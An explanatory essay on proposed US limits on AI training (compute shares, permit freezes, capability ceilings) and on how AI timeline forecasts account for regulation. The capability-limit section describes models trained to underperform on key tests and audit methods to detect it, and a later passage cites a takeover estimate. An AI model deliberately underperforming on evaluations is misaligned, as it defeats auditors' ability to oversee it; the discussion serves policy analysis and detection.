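A pause on training would at least let people keep the models they already have. Under a rule that reserves compute for serving customers, those models might even become cheaper. If the ban on precursor traits covers current models, people could lose access to them.

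### Rivals abroad

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimates that the US leads China by six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose that lead, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The US could use that year to reduce the risk, and resume at full speed if China came close to overtaking it.

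This plan assumes that American officials would know how close China was, even if a Chinese developer kept its best model for internal use. They would need good intelligence and some margin for error.

The AI Futures Project also argues that a fast American developer with poor security helps China too, because spies can steal the model soon after it exists. Slowing down to improve security could therefore leave the US with a larger lead later. That is plausible, but only if developers use the time for security.

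An agreement with China could last much longer than a slowdown by the US alone. Sanders and Khanna both urged Trump to seek limits with Xi, and the superintelligence bill would make seeking them official policy. But inspections require trust, and a reader of the AI Futures Project post noted that the US did not set up its agency for on-site nuclear inspections until 1988, after decades of arms negotiations.

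### How fast Congress could act

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. A reader who knows administrative law well replied that no existing statute mentions training runs, compute shares or limits on capability. The president has emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has refused to extend them to peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is meant to increase factory output, so using it to limit data centers' activity would likely prompt a lawsuit. The reader estimated that a new statute, a new agency and its first rules would take four to six years. The AI Futures Project forecasters' median dates for fully automated programming range from 2027 to 2030, so the rules would probably come too late.

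Congress can pass major laws quickly in a crisis, as it did within days after the September 11 attacks and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It could also write a pause directly into a statute, as the Sanders-Casar bill would, without waiting for an agency to make rules. If the new department took three years to write its rules, the pause would last three years, so delays in rulemaking would lengthen the slowdown rather than postpone it.

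The greater obstacle is political, because Trump opposes a slowdown. Supporters would need to change his mind or win two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies they were free to slow down by themselves, and that he prefers product liability to government approval. But the employees wrote their letter because a company that slows down alone expects to fall behind its competitors. Liability also works poorly against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

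### Better algorithms

Better algorithms can make up for a limit on the size of training runs, as the Claude models of 2026 showed. The options above would also limit the search for better algorithms, by restricting either the compute for experiments or the AI models that help design them.

A legal pause on training wouldn't stop AI progress completely, because researchers could still think, read and publish, and chips would continue to accumulate. Suppose that during a two-year pause the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year. A developer would restart with about 14 times as much effective compute as before. Effective compute normally grows 17.5-fold a year, so that is 11 months of progress, and the pause could delay the developer by only about 13 months once it put the new chips and algorithms to use. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly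 for international agreements, because a long pause could build up a huge stock of unused compute, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities if the agreement collapsed.

### Abuse of power

Officials who can stop a training run can also use that power to benefit one company over another or demand political favors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and safety to report to it informally. The center is supposed to be independent, and Congress might well want it to measure capabilities under a pacing law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude shows how easily the government can come into conflict with a single developer.

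The AI Futures Project accepts that biased or corrupt officials are a real problem, especially for a risk ceiling, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A uniform compute share gives officials much less discretion. They could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but an investigator could check the records. Congress has to choose between a crude rule that is hard to misuse and a more precise one that requires trustworthy officials.

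Supporters of a limit can also reply that a few people already hold this power, since without a law the heads of the leading companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each promised to stop or pause development under some conditions, but says they haven't taken meaningful steps to back up those promises.

### Freezing permits and limiting capabilities

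Limits that slow training incidentally are much easier to enforce than limits on training itself. A governor can freeze data center permits within weeks because builders already need permission and an agency only has to stop granting it. Outsiders can also check compliance from public records and satellite images, as they did in Texas. Developers don't need permission to train a model, and a data center used to train a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions.

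To enforce a capability limit, auditors must first measure what a developer's models can do, including unreleased ones. The AI Futures Project suggests combining many tests, some of them private, into one index. A developer could train its model to do badly on the tests that matter. To check for this, auditors could briefly train the model on AI research tasks to see whether hidden skill appears, and have other AI systems search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

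Enforcing a capability limit would require access that companies now give voluntarily. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, and several companies shared information for its *Frontier Risk Report*. But readers of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that those companies could redact findings and withdraw, which they would be most tempted to do when an audit was about to stop a training run. Congress would have to create a legal right of access similar to the one that lets bank examiners enter a bank and inspect its books.

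The compute shares would be easier to check than capabilities, because auditors could count how many chips served customers and for how long. A permit freeze is even simpler, but it doesn't affect chips already running, and it delays a hospital's large data center as well as OpenAI's. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a safety share of 5 to 20 percent now and vetting auditors in advance, so the government would not have to start hiring them during an emergency.

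## How AI timeline forecasts account for regulation

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability. New laws could change that date, but forecasters often leave them out, and the headline year alone doesn't show whether they did. Forecasters have four common ways to deal with regulation: exclude it, multiply the probability of reaching that level by the chance of avoiding regulation, lower an input such as compute, or adjust the final date by judgement.

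### Excluding regulation

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told them to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047.

The AI Impacts survey's assumption of no major disruption to research is vague. A worldwide ban on AI research would clearly be a major disruption, while a copyright ruling or an eight-week permit freeze would not. Between those extremes, each researcher had to decide what to leave out. The survey also asked about feasibility rather than adoption, so a law that keeps AI out of hospitals shouldn't affect the answer. The survey date is therefore an estimate of when AI could do the tasks if governments mostly left research alone,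 and quoting it as a prediction of what will happen omits that condition.

### Multiplying by a chance of avoiding it

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the second method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They listed ten conditions that would all have to be met for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met. They put the probability of avoiding derailment by regulation at 70 percent.

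| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for human-level AI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below those of human labor | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

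The product is about 0.4 percent. Without the regulation factor it would be about 0.6 percent, so regulation contributed very little to the low figure, which comes mostly from the technical and economic conditions.

The 70 percent figure doesn't transfer directly to other forecasts. Derailment here means AI not arriving by 2043, so a law that delayed it from 2030 to 2032 would not count. To derail a technology that was otherwise ready in 2028, a law would have to hold for 15 years. Multiplying a 60 percent chance of reaching a milestone in 2027 by 0.7 implies a 30 percent chance that a law will stop it within about a year, which is very hard to believe while President Trump opposes a slowdown.

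Multiplying probabilities is also a problem when the conditions overlap. If a governor's refusal to issue permits contributes to a power shortage, a careless forecaster could count the refusal twice, once under regulation and once under power.

### Lowering an input

Forecasters who model AI progress from its inputs can account for a law by asking which input it restricts. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030. It calculated separate limits from electric power, chip production, data, and the time signals take to travel between chips. Power gave the lowest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the limit from data was roughly ten times higher.

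If permit refusals halved the power available for a single run, the largest feasible run would shrink to 10²⁹ FLOP, and developers whose compute was growing fivefold a year would be delayed by about five months. Removing some text from the training data would have no effect, because power would still be the tighter limit. Developers do best to increase model size and text together, so the compute that a stock of text can support grows with the square of the number of tokens. Laws would therefore have to remove more than two-thirds of the text before data became the tighter limit. The main advantage of this method is that forecasters have to check whether a law restricts the input that limits training.

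Laws on the use of AI affect timeline forecasts through investment. In Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, investment pays for the compute to train and run more capable systems, which automate more work and so encourage more investment. A restriction on sales would weaken that feedback loop. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. The estimate helps predict how many models a law with a compute threshold will cover, but a law doesn't delay a model just by covering it.

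A lasting slowdown in compute can have a very large effect, as Whitfill and colleagues found. Their model, in which compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, links the time horizon of AI models (the length of task they complete half the time) to compute. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derived a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

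One forecast was rerun with OpenAI's own compute projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, instead of the historical trend. The date when AI can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the time before developers reach them falls in the slow period. This slowdown came from a company's spending plans, but in the model, a law that reduced compute growth by the same amount would have the same effect.

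There is limited evidence for the rule that halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms hardly differ between sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. When the forecasting model also included research staff, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The most questionable assumption is that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could cause AI progress to accelerate rapidly without more chips.

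### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed the pacing rules, built a model that does include AI researchers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The forecasters project how much compute the leading developer will have. They divide it in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders.
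2. They multiply compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, the amount a developer would need to train an equally good model with present-day methods.
3. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again.
4. Human and AI coders together, along with the compute for experiments, determine how many experiments the developer can run. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, determines how much it learns from each.
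5. What the developer learns raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the calculation returns to step 2.
6. A milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the level that the milestone requires.

Forecasters repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers to produce a distribution of dates. A law that reduces a developer's compute limits both training and experiments. It also leaves the developer with weaker AI coders, which slows later research.

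The required level in step 6 is hard to choose. The AI Futures Project uses three methods to choose it for Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two of the methods extrapolate time horizons and the leading company's revenue, respectively. The third, which the project trusts most, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

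A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in May 2028. If a law stretched the doubling time from five months to six, Automated Coder would arrive a little over four months later.

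These inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from an experiment by METR, while estimates in an April survey of Anthropic employees averaged 4. The forecasters think the employees probably overestimated. The three methods still gave very similar dates, which surprised the forecasters. They admit they could have chosen parameters to fit what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results beforehand.

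### The latest dates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the team's medians for the milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them had given it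 a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how uplift rises with general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

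The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It made the update quickly and warns that the modeling may contain errors, though it doubts that any would change the broad conclusion. A single report on one company shifted the group's forecasts by more than most of the estimated legal delays for data centers or data.

All of these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition the project made explicit in August. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had left such delays out. So although the model can include legal limits, its published dates exclude new ones, much as the AI Impacts survey does.

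### What the pacing rules would do to those dates

The forecasters can still use the model to compare laws. Since August they have explicitly simulated the leading developer's training runs, partly because a better algorithm doesn't help until someone trains a model with it. The change also lets them estimate the effect of rules that reduce the compute available for AI development.

For the compute-share proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes that the rule starts when Automated Coder arrives. It also assumes that the published safety research helps as much as adding another 5 percent of compute to the 5 percent left for improving capabilities. The project charts the resulting timelines but doesn't quantify the delay in the text.

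If capability research previously used 80 percent of a developer's compute, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, a rule that reduces this to an effective 10 percent is an eightfold cut. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, that cut would delay progress by roughly nine months. The delay would rise toward 15 months if a lack of experiments also slowed algorithmic improvement. Both delays would be shorter if AI was already speeding up research when the rule began, because developers would normally be making more progress each month.

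Compared with the compute shares, the rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research allows faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. Developers keep all of their compute, but the models they may use fall further behind the newest ones as progress speeds up.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the scenario does not present this delay as a forecast.

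### Adjusting by judgement

No model includes everything, so forecasters usually adjust the output before publishing it. Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70 percent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent, mainly to account for unknown unknowns. Eli Lifland also moved his forecast later, because the model could contain mistakes and because developers might find it harder to get suitable data than the model implies.

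Neither made these changes to account for legislation, but a forecaster who expects a moratorium could adjust in the same way. Halstead might cut his 60 percent to 50, for example. The method can include possibilities that are hard to model, such as a public panic after an accident. But unless the forecaster states how much of the adjustment is for law, readers can't tell whether a date of 2032 reflects slow algorithmic progress or an expected ban.

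Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that AI will take longer to develop. They are weaker evidence about regulation, because no government seriously restricted the leading developers' training in those 18 months.

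### A 20 percent chance of a two-year halt

An explicit calculation is easier to argue about than an instinct. Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance of a law that delays a milestone by two years. The mean date moves by:

0.2 × 24 months = 4.8 months

The median, the date with equal chances on either side, can move by less. Suppose there are 100 equally likely arrival dates, spread evenly from January 2028 to the end of 2029. Fifty fall before January 2029, so that is the median. If 20 of the 100, chosen evenly across the period, are delayed by two years, ten of them move from the early half to after the end of 2029. That leaves 40 dates before January 2029, so the median has to move late enough to include ten more. The 80 dates that weren't delayed are spread over 24 months, or about 3.3 a month, so the median moves three months later.

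If the halt lasted ten years instead of two, the mean would move by two years, but the median would still move by only three months. The median depends on how many dates fall before it, not how late the others are. Publishing only a median can therefore hide a small chance of a very long delay.

The median and the mean both move by 4.8 months if the original dates are spread evenly over ten years instead of two, because most of the delayed dates stay within the original range. The difference between the two shifts matters most to people who are confident that a milestone is close.

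If a forecast assigns a 20 percent chance to a law that delays an AI milestone by two years, the mean delay is 4.8 months. Two corrections usually make it smaller. First, a halt can delay the milestone only if it begins before the milestone arrives. If half of the possible arrival dates come before Congress could act, and the law has a 20 percent chance of affecting the rest, the mean delay falls to 2.4 months. Second, chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, so a two-year halt might delay the milestone by only about 13 months. That correction by itself would reduce the mean delay from 4.8 months to 2.6.

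### Six months of lost construction

A freeze on data centers takes more steps to convert into a date. Take a loss equal to six months of American construction at the 2028 pace, which is about a quarter of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add from 2026 through 2028. Assume that frontier developers lose the same share of their training compute, that it then grows at its old rate, and that they never catch up. The delay in years is:

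delay = ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Assumption about algorithms | Delay |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 2.1 months |
| 3.5-fold improvement a year, whatever happens to compute | 1.2 months |
| The same, but all progress is twice as fast | 0.6 months |
| Improvement depends on compute for experiments | 1.2 months, rising toward 2.1 |

Compute grows fivefold a year in this example. Steady algorithmic progress raises the combined growth to 17.5-fold a year, which cuts the delay from two months to a little over one.

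The last row uses the assumption of Whitfill and colleagues. At first only training is affected, but with less compute for experiments, algorithms gradually fall behind where they would have been. Eventually developers reach each level of both chips and algorithms two months late. A model can therefore include algorithmic progress and still imply the full delay, if that progress comes from compute.

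Which row is closest to the truth depends on why AI progress has sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that better AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. In his view, this refutes the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but this doesn't show how much came from running more experiments. If Tadepalli is right, losing data centers would delay progress more than Davidson's account suggests.

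Most of the evidence that could settle this is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

### Double counting

The measured trend in AI developers' compute already reflects the laws in force at the time. Their compute has grown fivefold a year while they dealt with copyright suits, privacy regulators and zoning boards. Extending that trend assumes that legal obstacles will slow them about as much in the future.

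Measured growth in compute already reflects the effect of existing laws, so only new laws, or stricter enforcement of old ones, should lower a forecast based on that trend. Suppose that compute would have grown 5.5-fold a year without the existing laws, but grew fivefold with them. A forecaster who measures the fivefold growth and then lowers it to 4.5-fold to account for regulation has subtracted the same laws twice. The forecast time for a 125-fold increase then rises from three years to 3.2, an error of about two and a half months.

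Company projections can lead to the same mistake. OpenAI presumably allowed for some permit trouble when it planned its spending to 2030, and SemiAnalysis's construction forecasts take account of known delays. Someone who adjusts either forecast for an average permit delay may therefore count some delays twice. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, but it fits its model to progress made under real laws, so its forecasts in effect exclude future slowdowns and include existing ones.

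A trend measured in 2026 can't reflect the full effect of some laws already on the books, so a forecaster should add them. For example, a permit that Texas refused in 2026 affects a building due in 2028, and the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies gives existing data centers until February 2027 to get a license. A forecaster should also add limits that tighten automatically, such as a fixed allowance of new power in an industry whose demand keeps growing.

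### The current pace of progress

The overall figures show no sign that existing laws have slowed progress at the frontier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, about half the earlier doubling time of 218 days. The best public models can complete checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

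Progress in pretraining, the stage most exposed to limits on text and large data centers, has also sped up. METR's analysis found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Publishers were suing throughout the later part of that period, and websites were blocking more crawlers, but OpenAI's improvements elsewhere more than made up for any resulting setbacks.

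These measurements show that past laws neither halted frontier progress nor prevented it from accelerating, but they can't show how fast progress would have been without those laws. Suppose that existing laws lengthened the doubling time from 3.3 months to 3.6. Time horizons would grow tenfold in a year instead of about twelvefold, and developers would lose a month of progress every year. Nobody could detect that slowdown from the trend, because no otherwise identical company trained under different laws. Comparisons within the same company, such as Meta's much shorter pause in Britain than in the EU, are better evidence about a particular law, although they cover much less.

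At the same time, AI began to do more of the research, developers found better training methods, and investors paid for far more chips. Any of these changes could hide a slowdown caused by a law. If a law delayed construction, the figures also might not show it until two years later.

The measurements are also strongest in the kinds of work that data law restricts least. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found no similar change on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one. If privacy or copyright law is holding back models' medical or legal abilities, a graph of programming tasks would not show it.

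Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and that people with long timelines often expect the difficulty to come afterward, when AI has to master other fields. Some of them think developers will struggle to collect data from those fields. Much of that data is in patient records, company files and other legally protected sources. Privacy law could therefore delay AI that matches top experts at everything, even if it had no visible effect on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

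### Should forecasters expect a political reaction?

Governments may respond more strongly as AI becomes more powerful, and forecasters who expect this have a good argument for later dates. A forecast that assumes no new laws estimates when a milestone would arrive without them, rather than when it will actually arrive. A pause is possible, and nothing equally likely seems to offset the delay it would cause. Past trends also can't reflect reactions to events that haven't happened yet. Forecasters who expect the fastest progress should often expect the strongest reaction, since voters and legislators will see the same systems that they do. If governments do respond more strongly, a date from a purely technical model would be too early, especially for milestones several years away.

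How much a forecast should allow for regulation depends partly on how soon it expects advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. On the shorter timeline, a law would have to pass almost immediately to make any difference. The longer one leaves time for another US presidential election and two more congressional elections. Suppose a two-year halt has a 3 percent chance of starting before a milestone forecast for 2027 and a 30 percent chance of starting before one forecast for 2031. The first forecast should then move back by less than a month and the second by about seven months.

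A political reaction could also speed AI up. A government that fears losing to China might approve power plants faster or help pay for data centers. Even the prospect of a restriction can bring work forward, as when Texas developers hurried to get permits before a new governor took office. An AI developer that expected a ban next year would have reason to start its largest training run now. These effects make it less clear which way to adjust a forecast, although a halt that governments enforced would surely outweigh a few months of hurry.

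*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not. Extrapolating trends has worked well for compute, but it is a poor way to predict a vote in Congress. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so even forecasters with the best records should become less certain. This is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, including some much later ones, more than to shift the median by a specific number of months.

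Forecasts are usually more useful when they give the technical date and the political adjustment separately. A legislator deciding whether to pass a pause needs to know what would happen without one, while an investor or a school planner needs a date that accounts for likely laws. A forecaster can provide both by stating, for example, a median of 2029 without new limits, a 20 percent chance of a halt before then, and an expected delay of 13 months if it happens. Readers can then change the 20 percent when Congress acts or fails to act, without guessing what else went into the forecast.
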